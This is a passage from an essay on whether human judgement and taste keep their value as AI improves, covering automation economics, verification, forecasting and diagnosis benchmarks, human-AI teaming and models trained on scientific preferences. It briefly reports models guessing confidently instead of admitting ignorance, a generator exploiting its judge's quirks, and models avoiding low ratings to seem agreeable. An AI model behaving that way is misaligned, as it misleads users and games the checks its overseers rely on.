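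Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) object to the bicycle model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* because, as AI systems learn to plan and act, they "increasingly internalize the very judgment capacities these models reserve for humans". Given how the earlier lists of safe skills turned out, it seems unwise to base a forecast on a limit to machine judgement.

### What is left of the job

People may gain from automation even if the machine doesn't help their judgement, because they have more time to use it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies an idea from the economist Michael Kremer to a single worker with a fixed number of hours. In 1993 Kremer used the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, caused by the failure of an O-ring seal, to describe production in which one bad step spoils the whole, so that the qualities of the steps multiply instead of adding up.

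Suppose a worker has eight hours and four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and her output is the product of the four qualities. She does best by giving each task two hours, for an output of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. A machine then takes over two of the tasks at quality 1.5, which is worse than hers. She spends four hours on each of the other two, raising output to 1.5 × 1.5 × 4 × 4 = 36. Even a machine of quality 1, half as good as she was, would leave output at 16. Her remaining tasks also become harder to automate, because a machine would now have to compete with quality 4. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans, 2026) gives the examples of a lawyer who moves from document review to strategy and a radiologist with more time for difficult diagnoses.

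The gain can be temporary. Suppose the machine costs nothing and keeps improving. Once its quality passes 2, the worker does best to keep one task and spend all eight hours on it. Her contribution, the output with her minus the output of the machine alone, is 135 when the machine's quality is 3, 432 when it is 6, and zero when it reaches 8. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly, so a steady rise in the value of a worker's judgement doesn't guarantee that it will stay valuable.

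For judgement to become worth more, extra time must also improve the remaining work, and for some abilities it may not. In the Justified Posteriors interview, Benzell suggested to Goldfarb that if AI takes over a doctor's diagnoses, the extra hours may not improve the doctor's bedside manner. Goldfarb answered that in the long run hospitals could train a new kind of medical professional who is better with patients. People would then still do that work, but the doctor would not. Taste may not improve with more time either. A lawyer probably does devise a better strategy in four hours than in two, but an editor who sees in ten seconds which opening paragraph is better will not see it more clearly after an afternoon.

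Higher output per worker doesn't determine how many workers a firm needs. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, gives the example of ten people who each make one calculator a day. If each can suddenly make ten, and customers still want only ten, nine people lose their jobs. If the lower price makes customers want many more than a hundred, the firm hires. The essay adds that jobs made up of few tasks, such as lorry driving, are in more danger than jobs made up of many, such as management consulting, because automating a job's last task saves a whole salary.

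Pay also depends on how many people can do the tasks that remain. Gans cites work by Autor and Neil Thompson on this. Wages can rise when machines take over the easy parts of a job, because fewer people qualify for the rest, and can fall when machines take over the expert parts, because more people qualify.

### Checking as the scarce part

Catalini and colleagues argue that the scarce resource is verification, which means checking whether work is right or good. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result hardly falls because it depends on human time and experience. They think chat, pictures and short pieces of code caught on first because people can check them in seconds. In longer and riskier work, firms will be tempted to skip the check, because they keep the savings while others bear much of the damage. They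 expect pay to move towards people who can vouch for AI's work and accept liability for it.

Scientists already do some of this checking. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a theoretical paper, models how the demand for checking might change as AI improves. In its model, the time a sensible person spends checking grows with the logarithm of the AI's error rate, so cutting errors from 10% to 1% saves as many minutes as cutting them from 1% to 0.1%. If AI writes a report in seconds, checking it can take up most of the remaining human time even when errors are rare. In this model, checking stays valuable for a long time, until the AI passes a threshold where the best policy is not to check at all.

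The same model estimates how much time people lose by trusting AI too much. If finding an error takes 20 minutes on average, a person who trusts the AI three times as much as they should appears to work faster but loses about 18 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. The paper's only experiment used AI reviewers, so it does not show that people behave this way.

Catalini and colleagues assume that checking remains a human job. They warn that an AI checking another AI will share its blind spots. That is a fair concern when the checker works by the same kind of guessing, but it does not apply to a proof-checking program such as Lean. Machines can make checking cheap where a rule settles whether work is correct, but it stays scarce where it needs judgement or taste.

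Even if checking is scarce, checkers may not be well paid, because people can sometimes spot faults in work they couldn't do themselves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes firms that give AI a chain of consecutive steps and hire one worker, possibly a less skilled one, to oversee and check the result.

### Ideas waiting for a test

According to all these arguments, the bottleneck will move as AI speeds up part of the work. In the simplest version, from the economists Jones and Tonetti, if the output of every task but one became unlimited, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. The best evidence so far on which task will become the bottleneck comes from science.

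Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Most put the time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported a shift towards safer questions and substantial time spent verifying AI output.

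The survey supports the idea that the bottleneck moves, though not conclusively. Its researchers mostly work at Google, which sells AI, and they relied on scientists' reports of their own time, which can mislead. In an experiment cited in *Counting the Bandages*, experienced software developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools. The survey also has no comparison group, so backlogs might have grown without AI. Still, scientists who found AI useful had no obvious reason to invent a growing backlog of untested ideas, which is what one would expect if ideas now arrive faster than laboratories can test them. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery is still constrained by the kinds of task that AI may not yet be good at. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for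 science funders.

A growing backlog of ideas makes laboratory space more valuable as well as judgement. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, one idea in ten is right, and AI lengthens its list from 20 ideas to 200. If nobody there can tell which ideas are promising, it still makes one discovery a year. A scientist with good research taste, meaning the ability to tell which questions and methods are worth pursuing, might pick ideas of which one in five is right, which would double the number of discoveries. Adding a second laboratory would also double it. The survey can't show whether scientists lack taste or laboratory space more, and demand for technicians and equipment might rise faster than demand for people who choose well.

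If testing became cheap, scientists would have less need to choose between ideas, and AI may do some of the choosing. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes selection as the problem that remains once scientific reasoning is abundant, but there the selecting is done by AI agents, which have to decide which calculation or simulation to run next before any idea reaches a laboratory. Google's Co-Scientist already ranks biomedical hypotheses by having agents debate them. The tilt towards safer questions is also a poor sign for those who expect taste to flourish, because it suggests that some scientists with more ideas than they can test are choosing the less risky ones.

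## Is human judgement better than AI's, alone or combined with it?

Psychologists were already comparing expert judgement with mechanical prediction in the 1940s, and the experts seldom did better. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained experts' predictions with those of a simple statistical formula, for example about which prisoners would break parole. In all but one, the formula did as well as the experts or better. This is a serious problem for the argument that judgement gains value as AI spreads, which assumes that people add something the machine lacks.

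### Formulas against experts

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of using the same information. In the clinical method, an expert thinks it over informally, perhaps with colleagues at a case conference, while the mechanical method applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation.

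*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than expert judgement. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. A 10% advantage isn't large, and the two methods were about equally accurate in about half the studies. But the experts had trained for years, and many of the formulas were simple enough to work out by hand.

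When a formula predicts better than experts, the main reason is that experts are inconsistent. A psychiatrist who reads the same file in March and in June may rate the patient differently because she is tired, or because the previous patient was much sicker. If she always applied her own standards, her ratings might correlate 0.60 with how patients turn out, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If her March and June ratings of the same files correlate 0.64, the usual statistical correction for unreliable measurement puts her actual accuracy at 0.60 × √0.64 = 0.48. A formula that weighs the evidence slightly worse than she does, and correlates 0.55 with how patients turn out, would still beat her because it applies its weights identically every time.

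In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their answers to a personality questionnaire. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, without using any correct diagnoses. The formula was usually more accurate than the clinician it copied.

People still had to choose which facts went into the equation, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that experts are good at choosing the facts but poor at combining them. Experts can also know things the equation leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who has just heard that the professor broke his leg should ignore the formula. But when Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the research in 1989, they found that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula did so too often, and were wrong more often than right when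 they did.

Language models lack part of the formula's advantage, because they can give different answers to the same question. But a developer can cheaply ask a model the same question twenty times and average the answers, which a hospital can't do with a consultant.

### Doctors

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* comparing physicians with a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on cases that unfold step by step. It promoted the study in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In the study's preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the diagnostician, human or machine, starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions and orders tests, and revises the diagnosis as results come in. MAI-DxO runs several AI agents that imitate a panel of doctors and debate the possibilities, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026),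 a Chinese news report.

The researchers tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO and physicians on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and a separate set of ordinary emergency-department cases. On the difficult cases, MAI-DxO made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

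The result on the difficult cases is less impressive than it looks. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that in the 2025 version of the study, Microsoft barred its 21 generalist physicians from using search engines and textbooks or consulting colleagues. When Microsoft later allowed references, the system's lead fell from 61 percentage points to 47. The comparison still left out specialists, so it shows that the system beats generalists on cases they would normally refer to a specialist.

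The emergency cases are better evidence, because generalists see patients like these all the time. They came from a database of real emergency visits, and a 33-point gap is too wide for one or two unfair rules to explain. But Microsoft was testing its own product on simulated patients, and the simulation did not measure treatment or recovery. The company plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently.

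IT之家 also reports that much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and that Microsoft's arrangement of agents added to it. AI may therefore get better at diagnosis relative to doctors each time a general-purpose model improves, even if nobody is working on medical uses.

### Forecasters

Forecasting is a stricter test of judgement, because nobody knows the answer when the forecaster gives a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

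The best human benchmark is the superforecasters, people who consistently ranked near the top in forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI systems on a test called ForecastBench. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best models, a lead equal to about a year of AI progress, and projected that the two would be level in November 2026. In July, ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

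The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events, while its other questions come from economic and similar data.

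Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an obvious interest in the result. But its *Not So Fast* makes the fair objection that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. The institute admits that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for the autumn.

Another problem is that forecasters on the market questions could see the current market price. *The copier line* compares 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with a strategy of copying that price. Copying would have beaten 442 of them, and none of the others demonstrably beat it. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore take little judgement.

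Metaculus, a forecasting website, keeps its human baseline current by having professional forecasters and bots answer the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of leading bots against a team of professionals. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
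| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead over the bots grew until mid-2025 but had nearly vanished by the following spring, so extrapolating from the first four seasons would have been badly wrong. Chance could easily explain the summer gap (p = 0.935), though this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

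Experienced forecasters have noticed the change. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) retracts his claim from a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

AI caught up with ordinary people at forecasting sooner than it did with superforecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters, but fell to 22nd within a year, by October 2025. A manager choosing between her own hunch and a good AI forecast of next year's sales should probably take the forecast.

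Managers usually need conditional forecasts, such as what sales will be if they cut the price compared with if they don't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions but lists conditional forecasts as an open problem. They are hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened if the manager had chosen differently. This leaves a gap in the evidence about AI, but people have no better record on these forecasts.

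### Confident when wrong

Good judgement includes knowing when one doesn't know, and some leading models are poor at this. In the autumn of 2026 the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis looked at the factual questions that each model failed to get right, and measured how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it couldn't answer. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The highest rate is about fifteen times the lowest, so the problem is probably not a limit of the technology.

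Models guess partly because developers' training methods and tests tend to reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance, according to Margondai and colleagues. On an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns a fifth of a mark on average, while a blank earns nothing. They add that models asked how sure they are have tended to answer between 80% and 100%, whatever their accuracy.

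In early 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, on triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They wrote 60 scenarios, had physicians agree on the right level of urgency for each, and varied details such as whether a relative played down the symptoms. The service recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended less urgent care than the emergency department in 52% of all the emergencies. In one asthma case, its answer mentioned early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

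The asthma answer identified the danger but recommended the wrong action, so the failure was in payoff judgement. The study compared the service with an agreed answer, not with nurses doing the same job, so it doesn't show that people do better. It also tested an earlier product under harder conditions than Microsoft's system faced, since MAI-DxO could order a test before giving a diagnosis. It does show that a high score in diagnosis is little guarantee of good advice to a frightened person at home.

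### A person plus a machine

If people and machines make different mistakes, a team of both should beat either alone. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for this and recommends combining superforecasters with AI. There is some evidence that mixing sources of judgement helps. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the prices on busy prediction markets, but a weighted average of its forecasts and the prices beat the prices alone. Meehl would have advised combining them by formula in this way.

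In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to a summary by Margondai and colleagues, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23. A gap of 0.23 is enough to move an average performer from the 50th percentile to about the 41st.

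Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that adding AI improved the result when the person was better than the AI (an effect size of 0.46), but adding a person made it worse when the AI was better (−0.54). They also found that combining the two led to losses when the task was to make a decision and gains when it was to create something.

These figures are dated, because most of the experiments used simple classification software from before today's language models. Their results also varied enormously. But the pattern is worrying for human judgement, because AI is now the stronger partner in more tasks.

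Later experiments fit the pattern. In a 2024 study by Ethan Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although giving them the patient's history did. The team concluded that, unless radiologists stopped misusing the predictions, hospitals should usually send a case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

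### Why people reject good advice and accept bad

The radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own, though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients like the one being examined have pneumonia, and a faint shadow on the film leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the chance at 25%. Because both are reacting to the same shadow, the right answer is still 25%. Someone who treats the two opinions as separate evidence counts the shadow twice. The odds start at 1 to 9 and triple with each opinion, which gives a 50% chance.

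It is hard to overrule a more accurate AI well, because a person has to recognise the cases where she is more likely to be right. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 75%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 30% of the questions, and the AI will be right in three-quarters of those. If the person always defers to the AI, she scores 90%. If she insists on her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she scores 82.5%. If she could insist on it only when she was right, she would score 97.5%, so her judgement could add at most 7.5 points.

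People often lack that knowledge. They can see their own reasons but usually not the machine's, so their own seem stronger. They also forgive their own mistakes more readily than a machine's. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a person.

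The opposite error, accepting bad advice, has more to do with effort. Checking is tedious, and it rarely finds a mistake when the tool is nearly always right. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. In another, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Accuracy also fell among more experienced radiologists, though by less.

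Some remedies work under narrow conditions. In their own experiments, Margondai and colleagues found that showing people more about how a system reached its advice helped them trust it to the right degree, though some felt they had lost independence. Other researchers had two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge who could not see all the evidence, and the judge's accuracy rose from 60% to 88%. The gains shrank or disappeared when the judge could see all the evidence.

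Ben Green studied 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people largely cannot do it, which is a problem for laws that require a human decision. His conclusion goes further than the experiments support, because a person who is better than the AI does improve the result. But it fits people whose whole job is to approve the output of a stronger machine.

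### Who gains from AI advice

Averages may hide people whose judgement complements AI. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI mentor built on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp. On average, the mentor had no detectable effect on their businesses. But owners who had been doing well beforehand did about 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

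In a later analysis, the researchers found that the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose and carried out different suggestions. This difference is close to what advocates of judgement have in mind, but the experiment did not measure judgement. A thriving shop may also have had more savings or a better location, and an owner with savings can afford to act on good advice. The struggling owners would have done better to ignore the mentor, or to have one that also judged which of its suggestions suited their business.

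For a few months there seemed to be much stronger evidence that human judgement complements AI. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an American company that gave 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for proposing new materials, in randomly timed waves. Those with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and the paper's explanation was that the best could tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. Journalists and economists widely cited it as proof.

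In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Autor and his MIT colleague Daron Acemoglu, who had both praised the work, disowned it too. Its figures can't be relied on, though articles about the value of taste still cite them.

The withdrawal leaves the claim with much weaker support, though it doesn't show that the claim is false. No other study had followed so many skilled workers and tied their gains so directly to the ability to choose among a machine's ideas. The remaining evidence is the Kenyan experiment, in which the role of judgement is an inference, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's result that AI helps people who already outperform it.

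### Deciding what matters

The studies above all score judgement against a right answer, which decisions about what matters do not have.

Triage depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as on how likely an emergency is. Suppose a person's symptoms give a 5% chance of an emergency. If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as a wasted trip to hospital, she should go, because the trip is worth making whenever the chance is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If it is only 9 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 10 and she should stay at home. Even a perfect estimate of the chance would not settle which ratio is right. The physicians in the Mount Sinai study were partly agreeing on a ratio when they agreed on the proper level of urgency.

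In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, one version of Microsoft's system reached 79.9% accuracy with tests costing an estimated $2,397 per patient, and another reached 85.5% at $7,184. Among a hundred patients, the more expensive version diagnoses about six more correctly and costs about $479,000 more, or roughly $85,000 per extra correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on what else the hospital could do with the money, whether the disease is treatable, and who is paying.

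Margondai and colleagues argue that writers on human judgement often confuse the ability to set goals like these with the ability to check a machine's work. A person can be poor at checking and still be entitled to set the goal. A patient needs no medical skill to be right that she would rather have six good months than two hard years, but she does need a person or a machine to tell her accurately what each would be like.

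It is less clear that people are better than machines at deciding for others. Doctors often ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed the studies in 2006 and found that relatives correctly predicted the patient's stated wishes about 68% of the time. A model trained on many patients' choices might do better, and some ethicists have proposed building one. It would still have to learn from people who had made the choice for themselves, and it could not determine what a hospital should do when the patient's wishes conflict with the family's.

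## Can AI learn taste?

Developers teach taste to AI models by training them on people's choices. An editor who can't explain why one opening paragraph is better than another can still pick the better one, and a few thousand choices like hers are enough to train on. Similarly, a model that predicted an unconscious patient's wishes from other patients' choices would not need a theory of a good life.

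### Training on preferences

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two trained models. A judge learned to predict which of two research papers scientists would cite more, and a generator learned to propose ideas that the judge rated highly.

The judge was trained on about 720,000 pairs of papers drawn from a set of 2.1 million. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and year, but one had many more citations. The judge reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons in writing and picks a paper, repeating this several times for each pair. Training then makes the reasoning behind correct picks more likely and the reasoning behind wrong picks less likely.

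A new idea has no citations yet, and a mark out of ten for a single idea tends to be arbitrary, so the generator's reward comes from a tournament. The generator reads a published paper and writes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares each idea with all the others. An idea's reward is the share of its contests that it wins. With four ideas there are six contests, and the rewards might look like this:

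| Idea | Contests won | Win rate | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1.34 |

An idea's adjusted reward is its win rate minus the group's average (0.5), divided by the group's standard deviation (about 0.37). Training makes the generator more likely to write ideas like A and B and less likely to write ideas like C and D, with the largest changes for A and D. A cap on each change and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model keep the generator from shifting too much towards one lucky answer.

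The rewards are relative, so if all four ideas are dull, the least dull still gets the highest reward. The generator also learns the judge's quirks. If the judge gave higher scores to titles containing the word "framework", the generator would soon use that word more often.

After training, the judge picked the more-cited paper in 82.7% of pairs, up from 69.7% before. Tong and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the judge picked the right paper whichever one came first, so random guessing would score 25%. This rule penalizes models that pick by position, as the smallest model they tried must mostly have done before training, when it scored 5.3%. The trained judge scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. On pairs of submissions to a machine-learning conference, it picked the one with the better review scores 88.5% of the time, although it had trained only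 on citations.

GPT-5.4, a general model, scored 81.6% on the same citation test without special training. Most of the ability to predict citations therefore seems to come from ordinary training on large amounts of text.

The evidence for the generator is weaker. Its ideas beat those of its untrained self 81.5% of the time, but the jury consisted of three AI models, and no scientist judged the ideas or tried them out. Tong and colleagues also trained a generator against a judge that had not been trained on the citation data, and that generator still won 73.0% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from learning what AI judges generally rate highly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the jury's verdicts may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

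### Can AI judge research?

Citations take years to build up, and they depend partly on who wrote a paper and where it appeared. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) therefore used journals as the standard in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They reduced articles to short pitches that gave the research question and the theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. The task was to identify which of four journal tiers had published each article. They then fine-tuned several models, giving them further training on a few thousand other pitches labelled with their tiers.

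For management research, they also tested people, using 120 pitches split equally among the tiers, so guessing would score 25%. The majority vote of 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. A panel of 174 junior researchers scored 40.8%. Eleven frontier models (the most capable at the time) averaged 31.1%. The best fine-tuned model, a small one that needed about an hour of training on a single chip, scored 59.2%.

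The comparison put the editors at a disadvantage. They normally read whole articles, but here they had only pitches without methods or results. Each pitch got only about three expert votes, and the experts had no labelled examples to learn from, while the management models trained on 4,479. The correct answer was also just what other editors had decided after reading the full article. A model can score well by learning which topics and theories the top journals favour, and some of the models' accuracy did depend on wording. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches, the accuracy of the smallest GPT-4.1 model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, although that of a larger version fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

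Still, an editor with twenty years in the field has seen far more than 4,479 articles, and seniority made no difference to the results. The editors were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, whereas the fine-tuned models were more confident when they were right in all eight social sciences tested. The models averaged 94.6% accuracy on the tenth of pitches they were most confident about. Gong and colleagues recommend that journals use such models to sort the most obvious submissions and leave the doubtful ones to people.

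By contrast, AI did worse than human experts in a test that used experts' opinions as the standard. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals written by a Claude model. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. The resulting benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, while researchers who had not taken part in the discussion of those proposals agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

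That gap is real, but the test was small. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5 was only just distinguishable from chance. None of the other models tested was clearly better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are strong at other work. Scores that stay near chance while models improve elsewhere support the claim that AI can't do this, but these scores cover only 92 pairs and less than a year of models.

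### Why the scores disagree

| Test | Standard | Coin toss | People | Best general model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Which paper has more citations | 25% | not tested | 81.6% | 82.7% |
| Gong and colleagues (management) | Which of four journal tiers | 25% | 41.6% | 38.8% | 59.2% |
| Baig and colleagues | Which proposal experts prefer | 50% | 77% | 60% | not tested |

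Part of the disagreement comes from how the question is asked. When Gong and colleagues asked general models to pick the better of two pitches, the models were right 74% to 79% of the time, even though models of the same kind scored close to chance when sorting pitches into four tiers. They could rank pitches but not identify the field's boundaries between tiers. A model that ranked all 120 pitches perfectly and then called every one of them "strong" would score only 25% on the sorting task. One frontier model did put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven never used the lowest tier. Gong and colleagues blame training on people's ratings, which rewards agreeable answers. If they are right, the general models' problem was more a tendency to avoid low ratings than an inability to judge quality, and a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning can correct it.

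The pairs also differ in difficulty. Tong and colleagues chose papers with very different numbers of citations. In the safety test, one model wrote all the proposals, and the weaker ones were removed before any researcher saw them, so the remaining differences were subtle. Each proposal answered a question, and the models marked proposals on how closely they answered it, which has little to do with taste and which the instructions told them not to do. Baig and colleagues found that hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

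The standards measure different things. Citations measure how useful other scientists later found a paper. They depend heavily on which topics become popular, and the topic is clear from the abstract. The safety researchers judged whether a particular plan would work and was worth doing. Expert judgement and citations can differ widely. In 2014, reviewers scored submissions to the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, and seven years later Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. The reviewers' scores were unrelated to citations among accepted papers but related among rejected ones, so the reviewers were better at spotting bad papers than at picking out the best ones. A judge that predicts citations well may therefore have learned little about how experts would compare two good ideas.

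It is less clear whether reasoning helps. Fable 5 scored 48% on the safety test when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned for as long as it could, but other models did not improve consistently. In management, a model trained to reason in writing before choosing a tier scored 40.3%, well below the models trained to name the tier directly. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that such judgement is tacit, like the editor's. But Tong and colleagues' judge reasons in writing and performs well, so the low score may be due to details of the training.

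### Can AI propose research?

Recognising a good idea is easier than having one. Tests of whether AI can propose good ideas range from narrow to open-ended, and in the narrowest, somebody else has already chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems of the kind that AI laboratories work on. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding program, the same for every model, did the programming. The score compares how much computing a researcher and the best expert need to reach the same result, so a researcher who needs half as much scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Model scores have doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final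 results has kept doubling about every 15 months, as it did before, so the newest models stand out mostly for needing fewer experiments.

These experts had limited time and computing, and some problems had only two of them. The result still counts against the idea that AI won't replace people at designing experiments.

Choosing the research question as well is harder for AI. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models to propose studies of American politics, after showing them summaries of 22 papers by the political scientist James Snyder. Doctoral students in the subject and AI models then compared the proposals blind with condensed versions of Snyder's papers. GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's 9% of the time. From January 2026 onwards, almost every new frontier model from the two companies produced designs that beat his more often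 than not, but most of these models still lost to Snyder on the importance of their questions.

Good design in this field has learnable rules. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, which are events that affect some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome, as a lottery does. Nobody has written comparable rules for identifying an important question. The human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were important, so Hall and Myers suggest that the models may have had no clear standard to meet. If so, the finding that the models ask worse questions is shaky.

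In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used researchers' published papers as the standard instead of asking graders for one. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how closely these resembled the papers published in 2026. On this measure, the agents reached 26% of the human level for the papers they cited and 18% for their ideas.

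The human level here is how closely the 2026 papers resembled each other. Their ideas scored between 10.5 and 13.9 out of 100, depending on the area, while the agents' ideas averaged about 2. The agents came closest to the papers on which problems to study and why, but hardly ever arrived at the same approach. In one example, a human team cut delays in a large model by retraining the part that decides which of its components to use. An agent with the same problem built a system to predict which components the model would need next, without changing the model.

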